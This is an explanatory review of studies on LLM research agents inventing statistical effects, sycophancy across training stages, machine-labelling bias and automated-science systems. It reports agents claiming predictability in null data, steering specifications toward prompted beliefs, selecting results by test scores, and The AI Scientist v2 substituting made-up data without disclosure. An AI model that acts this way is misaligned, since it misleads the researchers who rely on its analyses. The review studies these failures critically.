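In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) let agents decide how much evidence was enough. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight variables that might predict them. It had to either build a forecasting model that it believed would beat a simple benchmark, the average of all past returns, or conclude that no model would. In 110 of the simulated series, none of the variables had any predictive value.

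Claude Opus 5.5 claimed that its model would beat the benchmark in 34% of those 110 series, GPT-6.1 Sol in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44% and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, in 35%. A conventional regression test with a correction for multiple comparisons found a predictor in 8%. The request was not entirely neutral, since telling an agent to build a winning model may make it less likely to report that it failed.

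The agents demanded stronger evidence than an uncorrected significance test requires, but much weaker evidence than a corrected one. With eight useless predictors, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 34% if the tests are independent. Partly through bad luck, at least one was significant in 51% of the 80 series for which Liu reports the figure. An analyst who claimed success whenever the best predictor was significant would have been wrong in that 51%, while the agents made false claims in 16% to 42% of the same 80 series.

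Liu added a sentence telling the three commercial agents to claim success only if they could reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every specification they had tried. False claims fell to between 0% and 3%, but when a weak predictor did exist, Opus's detection rate also fell, from 74% to 45%, and Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. The drop in false claims may help explain why GPT-5.2-Codex, which also had instructions about significance, usually answered "no" on shuffled data.

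A more open-ended task can make the problem worse. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents reported a p-value below 0.05 in nearly every original analysis, though there was no effect to find. Correcting for their search multiplied the reported p-value by a median of 19, roughly the correction needed if an agent had run 19 separate tests and reported the best.

### Can an agent tell when its conclusion is fragile?

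Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether agents can identify which of their conclusions are unstable. If they can, users could ask the agent instead of running the analysis 100 times. The researchers gave each finished analysis to a second instance of the same agent, which read the code and the conclusion. It then estimated how many of 100 reruns, each with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. They compared this estimate with the share of actual runs that did.

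The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they put the analyses in the same order, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, so the agent seemed to hedge whatever the analysis looked like. The correlation was lower on shuffled data partly because the task was harder. Answers to the same question were often close together there, and predicting whether an answer of 22 is higher or lower than most others has little practical value. The result on real data matters more, because it means the agent was also poor at spotting fragile conclusions there.

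Liu compared the agents' stated confidence with outcomes. When an agent claimed that its model would beat the benchmark, it also gave the probability that the model would do so over the next 360 months.

| Agent | Average stated probability | Models that beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

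All four agents were overconfident, though the comparison counts runs without a usable model as failures, and even a real but weak predictor can lose to the benchmark over 360 months. In 3,990 runs, the commercial agents claimed success exactly when they put its probability at 50% or more. Knowing the precise probability as well as the claim barely improved predictions of which models would succeed.

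### Disagreement between analysts

Human analysts also reach different conclusions from the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts the best-known example, in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same red-card records. Of these, 20 found significant evidence of bias against dark-skinned players and 9 did not.

Rewolinski and colleagues compared these teams with GPT-5.2-Codex by having three data scientists score the 29 reports on the agent's scale from 0 to 100. About 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs scored above 50. The agent's answers clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. On this question, the agent was no more erratic than a group of experts. But its runs all came from one model, so they could share a mistake that independent teams would not.

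Agents given the same data can analyze it in similar ways. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data on a large stock market fund and asked whether six features of the market had changed. All 150 estimated the change by fitting a trend line, an approach that only 35% of human teams took in a similar project with different data. The measure of market efficiency differed by model, with 87 of the 100 agents running Sonnet 4.6 using one family of statistics and all 50 running Opus 4.6 using another.

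The agents still disagreed about trading volume. Ninety of them measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5%. Both groups were right, because the price of a share had roughly doubled. Within each group the estimates were almost identical. When the instructions defined the quantity exactly, as with the gap between buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found a change in the same direction. This kind of disagreement comes from a vague question and is not evidence for or against agents inventing effects.

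Bertran and colleagues removed that source of disagreement by telling their agents exactly which quantity to estimate. They collected 4,946 analyses from four models on three datasets, including the red-card data. An AI auditor passed 67% of them, and even the analyses that passed reached opposite conclusions about the same hypotheses. Telling agents in the prompt to look for confirmation shifted the conclusions much further than describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. The true effects are unknown, so nobody can say which of the conflicting conclusions were false.

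In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents opposing beliefs about whether immigration affects support for welfare, but asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, seeing the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one to report. On real data, the average estimates of the two sides differed by 0.020. After the researchers randomly shuffled the data to break the link between immigration and attitudes, the estimates still differed by 0.008 in the direction of the agents' beliefs. Because there was no longer a relationship to find, this difference had to come from which models the agents tried and which result they reported.

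Miao and colleagues' result on the shuffled data shows that a search can be biased even if no one asks for a particular answer. It doesn't show how many individual agents claimed a false effect, because they measured a gap between averages. The bias would be hard to spot in a finished report. Across the study's four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the chosen analyses, but it was given only a summary of each one and couldn't see the 99 models that the agent had left out.

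## Why would a model supply a cause where there is none?

Some agents analyzing shuffled data reported effects that nobody had asked them to find, so pressure from users can't fully explain invented causes. At least five mechanisms could contribute. A model might treat an assumption in the user's question as information, or imitate published research, which mostly explains effects. Training on people's preferences might reward agreement. A model might also defend a conclusion because it has already written it, and a more capable model might find more ways to reach the answer somebody wants. Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but they make different predictions.

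Much of the evidence comes from comparing the same model at different stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference training, they train it to give responses that raters prefer. Some developers publish a copy of the model from each stage, called a checkpoint, so researchers can see when a behaviour appears.

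### Cooperative reading

People usually ask why something happened only when they know that it did. A model that has learned this pattern could treat "Why did the drug raise recovery?" as a report that recovery rose, perhaps in a trial it hasn't seen. If this explanation is right, the model should defer more to credible sources and less to implausible claims. It should also stop inventing causes if the user says they have seen only the figures in the prompt. GPT-4o readily accepts false presuppositions about likely events, which fits this explanation.

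Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested the point about credibility. They gave 13 checkpoints from five model families multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence claiming that a particular option was correct. For questions that a model got right on its own, they measured how far a claim for a wrong option reduced the right answer's lead:

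push = log(odds of right over wrong, without the claim) − log(the same odds, with the claim)

A push of 1.4 divides the odds by about four. That would overturn an answer the model favoured by 3 to 1, but not one it favoured by 20 to 1. Counting only changed answers would therefore make a confident model look less suggestible than it is.

Every base model moved towards the suggested option, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor who specialised in the topic than when it came from a stranger who was almost always wrong. The order of influence among sources was much the same in the fine-tuned and preference-trained versions. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore doesn't require preference training.

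Much of this deference may have little to do with trust, though. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, yet it had between half and all of the professor's effect. A user who insisted on an answer also moved the models more than the professor did, which is odd if the models were weighing each claim as information.

### Training text

A model trained on scientific papers might expect an effect before it reads any data, because null results are rarely published. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 39,820 statistical articles published in political science journals from 2010 to 2024. 94% of the abstracts reported a significant result and 18% reported a null result; some reported both. Only about 2% reported nothing but null results.

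These figures are far from what the field's statistical power would produce. Briggs and colleagues take average power to be 25% and assume, generously, that three quarters of the hypotheses researchers test are true. At the usual 5% significance level, the expected share of null results is

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, the chance that all five are null is 0.8⁵, or about a third. To reconcile that with the 2% in print, Briggs and colleagues estimate that such a study has only about a 4% chance of being published with any of its null results in the abstract. Preregistered studies, whose authors file their plans in advance, did somewhat better, but just 6.3% of their abstracts reported only null results.

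A model trained on this literature would have learned from many discussions of why an effect occurred but few of why a study couldn't detect one. It would also have had few good descriptions of informative nulls to learn from, since only 0.42% of the abstracts claimed to rule out a meaningful effect. This can explain both invented benefits and the careless use of "no effect". If the account is right, these errors should appear in base models, even when the question is neutral, and should be worse when the data are hard to read. The high ratings for invented drugs are consistent with that last prediction, because the models had to judge the drugs from long lists of patient records.

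Other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-5.2-Codex usually answered "no" on shuffled data, and Balani and Panda's model rarely misstated the underpowered null when the request was neutral. Expectations learned from papers evidently don't override clear figures. Briggs and colleagues also measured only what journals publish, and political science abstracts are a tiny part of a model's training data. Publication bias could plausibly lead models to invent causes, but their data can't show whether it does.

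### Preference training

In a survey of 106 experts by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), 88.7% agreed that preference training was the primary cause of sycophancy. The idea owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

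Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a bias would spread. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two responses a rater would choose, then train the language model to earn high rewards without straying too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

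where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose every response that accepts the user's false belief earns one point more than every response that corrects it, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of acceptance by e, about 2.7. A model that accepted the belief half the time would now do so 73% of the time, but one that accepted it 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%. Preference training would therefore do most damage where the model was already undecided, which might be more common with a small trial than with a large one.

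The reward doesn't always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question containing a user's mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they repeatedly sampled responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

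That mixed picture may help explain what Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They followed three small open models through training and measured sycophancy with three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it, and a test by Perez and colleagues measures how often it agrees with the user's opinion. ELEPHANT evaluates advice, including whether the model validates the user or accepts a questionable premise.

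| Sycophantic responses | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
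| Validates or defers in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Agreement with opinions and deference in advice rose much more between the base model and the end of fine-tuning. The advice score includes acceptance of the user's premise, which is particularly relevant to loaded questions. This acceptance was already common in the base models and changed relatively little afterwards in most of them. That fits cooperative reading, although a base model may leave a premise unchallenged because most texts don't contradict their own opening.

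This evidence doesn't completely rule out preference training as a cause. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Raters' preference for agreement could have reached the small models through those examples. In all three families, the preferred responses in the preference data also scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

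Studies of training stages also disagree about when models start to give in to objections. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every fine-tuned or preference-trained checkpoint abandoned more correct answers than its base model did. The base models in the table gave in far more often than Yao and colleagues' did, but the simulated users in those tests supplied arguments and citations.

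Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. They wrote the model's opening verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user disagree. In most lines, models already yielded before fine-tuning, and later training could raise or lower the average. When the user stated the opposite opinion, OLMo 3 7B became more likely to drop the verdict, and the size of this effect jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as the developers added instruction-style text to the base model's training data. A "base" model may therefore have already seen plenty of assistant-like behaviour.

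Later training did change which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, after accounting for the released model's answers without pressure, data from the preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting where the released model would yield. Data from a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Two models with similar average scores could therefore mishandle different null results.

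None of these studies tested whether raters prefer a satisfying explanation to being told that the trial is inconclusive. If they do, preference training could encourage models to invent causes even when the user has expressed no opinion.

### Commitment to a conclusion

A language model writes its response piece by piece, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for what follows. Once a response begins "The drug raised recovery because", almost any fluent continuation will name a cause. This would be post-hoc reasoning, which supports a conclusion already reached. If models invent causes because they have already stated a verdict, they should invent fewer when they compare the recovery rates first, and they should also give reasons for an opening sentence that somebody else wrote.

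Claude Code came close to this in one of Alizadeh and colleagues' runs, when it introduced a decision rule after seeing the results the rule would be applied to. But it was also following an instruction to favour supporting results. By contrast, Sathyanathan and colleagues' models often expressed uncertainty before endorsing a false claim, which an early commitment to the claim doesn't explain.

Huang and Cai measured commitment more directly by planting opposite verdicts as the model's earlier answers and checking whether it repeated them after a neutral remark. A model unaffected by the planted verdict would drop it half the time on average. OLMo 3 7B dropped it 46% of the time at the end of its first stage of pretraining, so learning to predict text had given it almost no tendency to repeat an answer because it was presented as its own.

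A model's attachment to a planted verdict can also disappear when the user disagrees. On one moral question, about somebody who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, Hermes 3 had a 12% chance of dropping its planted verdict after a neutral remark and a 94% chance after an opposing opinion. For Meta's own assistant model, built from the same base, the chance rose from 49% to 60%.

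Yao and colleagues' experiment is even harder to reconcile with strong commitment, because stating an answer did not make models less likely to abandon it. When "I think the answer is B" appeared alongside the question and B was wrong, it overturned 12 to 52% of the correct answers given by fine-tuned and preference-trained models. When the same sentence came after the model had answered, it overturned 61 to 100%.

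However, these experiments measure what a model does after the user replies. A model that would abandon a verdict when challenged might still justify it throughout the rest of its original paragraph. The planted verdicts were also single words, with no explanation to continue, so the experiments provide little evidence about post-hoc reasoning within one response.

### Capability

A model that knows more statistics can think of more specifications, and some of them will probably give the answer a user wants. This should make capable models easier to steer in open-ended analyses, but not when there is only one estimate to report. The way Allen and Peterson's leading models shifted under pressure is consistent with this, although the trade-off between accuracy and stability is uncertain.

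The comparison between Claude Code and Codex also fits, since Claude Code ran more specifications and its verdicts were easier to steer. But the same pattern would appear if Claude Code were more willing to follow the instruction. Running more specifications also doesn't show that it is more capable, because a poor analyst can run 50 regressions too.

More capable models may do better in other tasks. GPT-4o rejected far more false presuppositions than two much smaller models did, probably in part because it had more factual knowledge. But size alone doesn't seem to remove suggestibility. When Yao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on models with up to 72 billion parameters, claims in the prompt still shifted the models' answers towards wrong ones.

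Capability may therefore explain how an agent finds a convenient specification, but something else, such as an instruction or a prior expectation, has to lead the agent to choose it.

### Which of these count as sycophancy?

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviour by whether a response favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. For positions that can be checked, 44 papers covered the explicit form, in which a model contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error. Only 11 covered the implicit form, in which the model leaves a false premise uncorrected.

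A model shows explicit sycophancy if it reads the drug trial correctly, then says the drug worked when the user objects. Sycophancy is implicit when the user asks "Why did the drug raise recovery?" and the model accepts the premise and answers with a story about inflammation. Fewer studies cover this implicit form. Choosing favourable specifications resembles another implicit form, in which a model selectively uses evidence to support a user's view on a contestable question.

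The taxonomy describes responses, so it can't identify their causes. Cooperative reading and a learned tendency to agree could both lead to the same inflammation explanation. If training text leads a model to invent a cause in reply to a neutral question, the error isn't sycophancy, because the user has taken no position for the model to favour. The same is true when a model defends its own opening sentence, or explains an imaginary effect because raters like explanations. Capability can contribute to both sycophantic and non-sycophantic errors, since it can serve a user's wishes or the model's own expectations.

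Ye and colleagues note that SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. Developers who train a model to withstand objections may not improve how it handles loaded questions, and neither that training nor a remedy for loaded questions would stop it from inventing causes unprompted.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The most useful experiment would give the same null results to a base model and to its fine-tuned and preference-trained descendants. Researchers would ask some copies what the trial showed and others why the drug worked. The accounts predict different patterns:

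| Account | Neutral question | "Why did the drug work?" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative reading | Few invented causes at any stage | Many, even in the base model |
| Training text | Many, even in the base model | Many, even in the base model |
| Raters reward agreement | Few at any stage | More after preference training |
| Raters reward explanations | More after preference training | More after preference training |

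Yao and colleagues' multiple-choice format would suit base models, which often can't hold a conversation. The options could include a benefit with a mechanism, a firm "no effect" and "the trial is too small to tell". Adding a sentence that only mentions one option would show how much of any shift in answers comes from repetition. Researchers would also need to test many different null results, since Huang and Cai found that models with similar averages can yield on different questions.

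All three studies of training stages used material such as general knowledge, mathematics, opinions and moral dilemmas. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for null results.

To test the effect of training text, researchers could train copies of one base model on different sets of papers, matched for subject and length, and then give each copy the same null results. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, would contrast well with standard articles. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 44% of registered reports had significant results, against 96% of standard articles.

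To test for commitment, researchers could vary only the order of the response, putting the verdict before the comparison of recovery rates in one version and after it in the other. They could also write the first sentence of the response themselves and see whether the model corrects it or supplies a mechanism.

To test the role of capability, researchers could give weaker and stronger models the same completed set of specifications and ask each for a conclusion, using both a neutral and a leading request. If stronger models are easier to steer only when they run their own analyses, the cause is probably their ability to find specifications. If they are still easier to steer with the fixed set, the cause must be how they weigh the results or follow the request.

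## What does automation do to the number of false findings?

The harm from a model inventing effects depends on how many false findings it adds and how many true ones appear beside them. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If the tests have 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. At the usual 5% significance level, they also produce false positives for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. That makes 125 findings, of which 36% are false. This share is much higher than the 5% false positive rate for each test of a false hypothesis because false hypotheses outnumber true ones by nine to one.

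Suppose an agent searches through specifications, and this raises the false-positive rate to 30%. It reports 270 false effects alongside the 80 real ones, so 77% of its findings are false. The search would probably find more of the real effects too, but even if it found all 100, 73% of the findings would still be false.

In general, if t is the share of hypotheses that are true and f is the false-positive rate,

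share of findings that are false = (1 − t)f / [(1 − t)f + t × power]

### What cheap analysis changes

Cheap analysis can change the number of hypotheses, their plausibility and the error rate, and each has a different effect.

| Scenario | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 1,000 more, equally plausible | 160 | 90 | 36% |
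| 1,000 more, only 20 of them true | 96 | 94 | 49% |
| The original 1,000, with a 30% false-positive rate | 80 | 270 | 77% |

Testing twice as many hypotheses of the same quality doubles the number of false findings but leaves the share of findings that are false unchanged. That share rises if researchers who once tested only their best ideas start testing everything. Agents might also propose worse hypotheses than people do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises an argument that systems trained on a literature full of positive results will inherit its publication bias when they generate hypotheses. But a model that has read the literature may still choose better hypotheses than a person who tests every pair of variables.

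The error rate matters most in this example, and it depends heavily on the instructions. In Liu's experiment, one sentence about the standard of evidence nearly eliminated the commercial agents' false claims. In *Inference after coding agents*, four agents asked for a compelling finding reported a significant result on 54% to 98% of datasets with no effects. At a 54% error rate, the 1,000 hypotheses would yield 486 false findings.

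The number of false findings in circulation also depends on how long they last. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) approximates this number by multiplying the rate of publication, the average amount of false evidence in each publication and the average time before correction. If 45 false findings appear each year and each survives for ten years, 450 are in circulation at any time. Based on a model of publishing, *Phantom Evidence* predicts that generative AI increases both the rate of publication and the amount of false evidence in each publication, without speeding up correction.

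### How many researchers use coding agents

The best available figures on researchers' use of coding agents come from Anthropic, which sells one. Its *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Although 81% had tried generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but 6% or less in public health, education and communication.

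Over the previous six months, agent users had posted about half a working paper more, or roughly 75% more, than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had started about 10% more empirical projects, but there was no sign that they had submitted more papers to journals.

The sample was not representative. Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted researchers who already liked such tools. Respondents reported their own output, and early adopters may already have been more productive than other researchers before they had agents. The survey counted papers, not the tests behind them. The number of tests could grow much faster because an agent can run far more specifications than a human team.

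### Labels that change the conclusion

Automation can introduce errors before any analysis starts. Social scientists often turn text into data by labelling it, for example by marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. Language models can now label thousands of texts cheaply.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead to a different conclusion from human ones. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with each model's labels.

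| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where human labels did show one. The overall risk weights these two groups equally, so it is half the sum of the three error rates.

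Random labels produced few false effects because random mistakes are equally common in both groups of texts. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced more than three times as many false effects, so its mistakes must have been more common in one group than the other. For instance, a model might be more likely to label an ambiguous sentence right-wing when it sounds like something a Conservative would write.

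With GPT-4o's error rates, the 1,000 hypotheses would produce about 237 false findings and 51 true ones, so roughly four in five findings would be false. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a "false effect" here means a disagreement with a null result from human labels. Some of those null results could be underpowered, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates from human labels are uncertain too. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, changing a few labels could make the result significant, and the rate of false effects approached 70%. But errors were still common when the p-value was far from 0.05.

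Missed effects were even more common than false ones. When machine labels produce a null result, such as no difference between two parties, they may have missed a difference that human readers would have detected.

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. These figures sound worse than they are, because each task had at least 90 combinations and one wrong result was enough for a hypothesis to count. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a researcher could still find a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025), an opinion paper, calls adjusting prompts until the expected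 result appears "PARKing", short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes".

Accurate labels gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, a model's labels scored 93% on a standard measure of agreement with human labels, yet half of the conclusions were wrong. Using only 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false effects to around 10%, but a sample that small misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine the two kinds of label also controlled false effects but missed up to 60 percentage points more real ones. Researchers who take these precautions will therefore get more null results caused by low statistical power.

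All 18 models are now old, and newer ones may label better. However, the gains from size were already shrinking. The overall risk fell by 14 points from the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion, and by only 5 points from 8 billion to 70 billion.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong number

*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested six models on 40 coding tasks in Stata, R and Python. A chatbot that only wrote the code succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 97% for an agent that could also run and revise its code.

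The agent almost eliminated loud failures, in which the script crashes or leaves out a result. It removed only about half of the silent failures, in which the script runs but returns a wrong value. Based on these figures together, about 6 of every 16 chatbot failures appear to have been silent, compared with nearly all of the agent's 3. An agent's code is therefore safer to use, but the fact that it runs without errors is no longer much reason to trust it.

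Agents make many more errors on harder tasks. *DARE* (2026) tested a tool that helps agents find suitable R functions, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the tool, 682 of 1,000 runs were incorrect, and 358 of those gave a wrong numerical or statistical result. With it, the totals fell to 378 and 209.

A wrong value can also come from a deliberate simplification. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild published analyses from their written methods. One study had estimated how much of a treatment's effect worked through an intermediate variable, which required several adjusted regressions. An agent replaced this procedure with a simple difference between two coefficients. The program ran but estimated a different quantity.

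These error rates don't translate directly into false findings, because a wrong value can hide an effect as easily as create one. But if people check only the results they dislike, they will recheck the code when an error removes an expected effect and publish the result when an error creates one.

### Systems that do the whole study

Some systems carry out a research project from the idea to the finished paper. Most of them work on machine learning, where a finding is usually a performance score. Researchers develop a method on training and validation data, then measure its performance once on a separate test set. Choosing a method because it did well on the test set is much like choosing a specification because it gave a low p-value.

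Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this habit. They had each system choose which experiment to pursue or report from sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst on every measure. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored the test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate.

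| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores. With the 10,000 test examples in this experiment, picking the best of five equally good methods would inflate the reported accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The inflation would be larger with a smaller test set or more methods to choose from.

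In another experiment from the same study, Luo and colleagues randomly corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, which the finished papers did not always mention, but it had not trained on the test data. Neither system selectively reported whichever performance measure made its results look better.

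Readers would have struggled to notice these flaws. Luo and colleagues had another model look for four kinds of problem in a balanced set of sound and flawed projects, with some of the flaws inserted deliberately. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper. With the code and full logs as well, it was right 74% of the time, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5% from a later version of the audit.

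Other audits found unsupported results. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, Beel and colleagues found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts from an earlier version of The AI Scientist. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 machine-written papers and reports that no existing system it tested was free of such failures, which included invented references and descriptions of methods that nobody had used. The researchers also used the audit to promote their own new system, so an independent check would be valuable.

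Automated peer review is unlikely to catch the problem on its own. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* also describes BadScientist, a study in which agents wrote papers without running any experiments and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them.

### Summaries of trials that found no benefit

A summary can turn a null result into a finding even when the study was sound. Authors often do this in their own abstracts. Medical researchers call it "spin" when reporting makes a treatment look better than the evidence supports. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

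*Caught in the Web of Words* tested whether spin misleads language models. The researchers used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results, each paired with a version that human experts had rewritten without spin. They asked 22 models to rate how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than the 0.71 points it had added to cancer specialists' ratings in an earlier study with the same abstracts.

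Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but spin still affected its ratings more than it affected the specialists' ratings. The models also reproduced the spin in summaries for the general public. Three models rated the summaries based on spun abstracts between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher for treatment benefit. No patients read the summaries, and the three models were susceptible to spin, so people might have reacted less strongly.

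The paired abstracts sometimes differed in content as well as tone. In the example the researchers print, the spun version says treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B. The rewritten version drops one favourable secondary result, adds the death rates and concludes that A was "not more effective". A reader could reasonably rate the two a little differently.

That rewritten conclusion is also rather strong. The trial's confidence interval ran from a 26% lower rate of disease progression with treatment A to a 14% higher rate, so the data could not rule out a useful advantage. A model that learned to prefer the rewritten abstract might overstate null results instead of inventing benefits.

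*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models described the results more broadly than the studies had, even when asked to be accurate, and the three worst did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Leaving out a study's limits can turn an underpowered null result into a firm claim of no effect.

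### What happens to the reader's confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, examined how a chatbot that goes along with a user affects the user's beliefs. They start with a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

Suppose the user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and guesses that the rule is "add two each time", when it is really "all the numbers are even". The chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits the guess. That sequence fits both rules, but "add two" permits far fewer sequences, so 8-10-12 is a more likely random example under that rule. A rational user who thinks the chatbot picked the example at random should therefore become more confident in "add two", even though an example chosen to fit the guess is no evidence for it.

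Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the guesses users might make and the examples they would receive,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any rule, d₀ is the original evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example. As a group, users end up no closer to the truth than they started, although individual users grow more certain.

The researchers then ran the task with 557 people. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then received new sequences from GPT-5.1 over two more rounds. All the sequences were supposed to fit the true rule. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the chatbot.

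| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With a fifth version, which flattered the user but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise.

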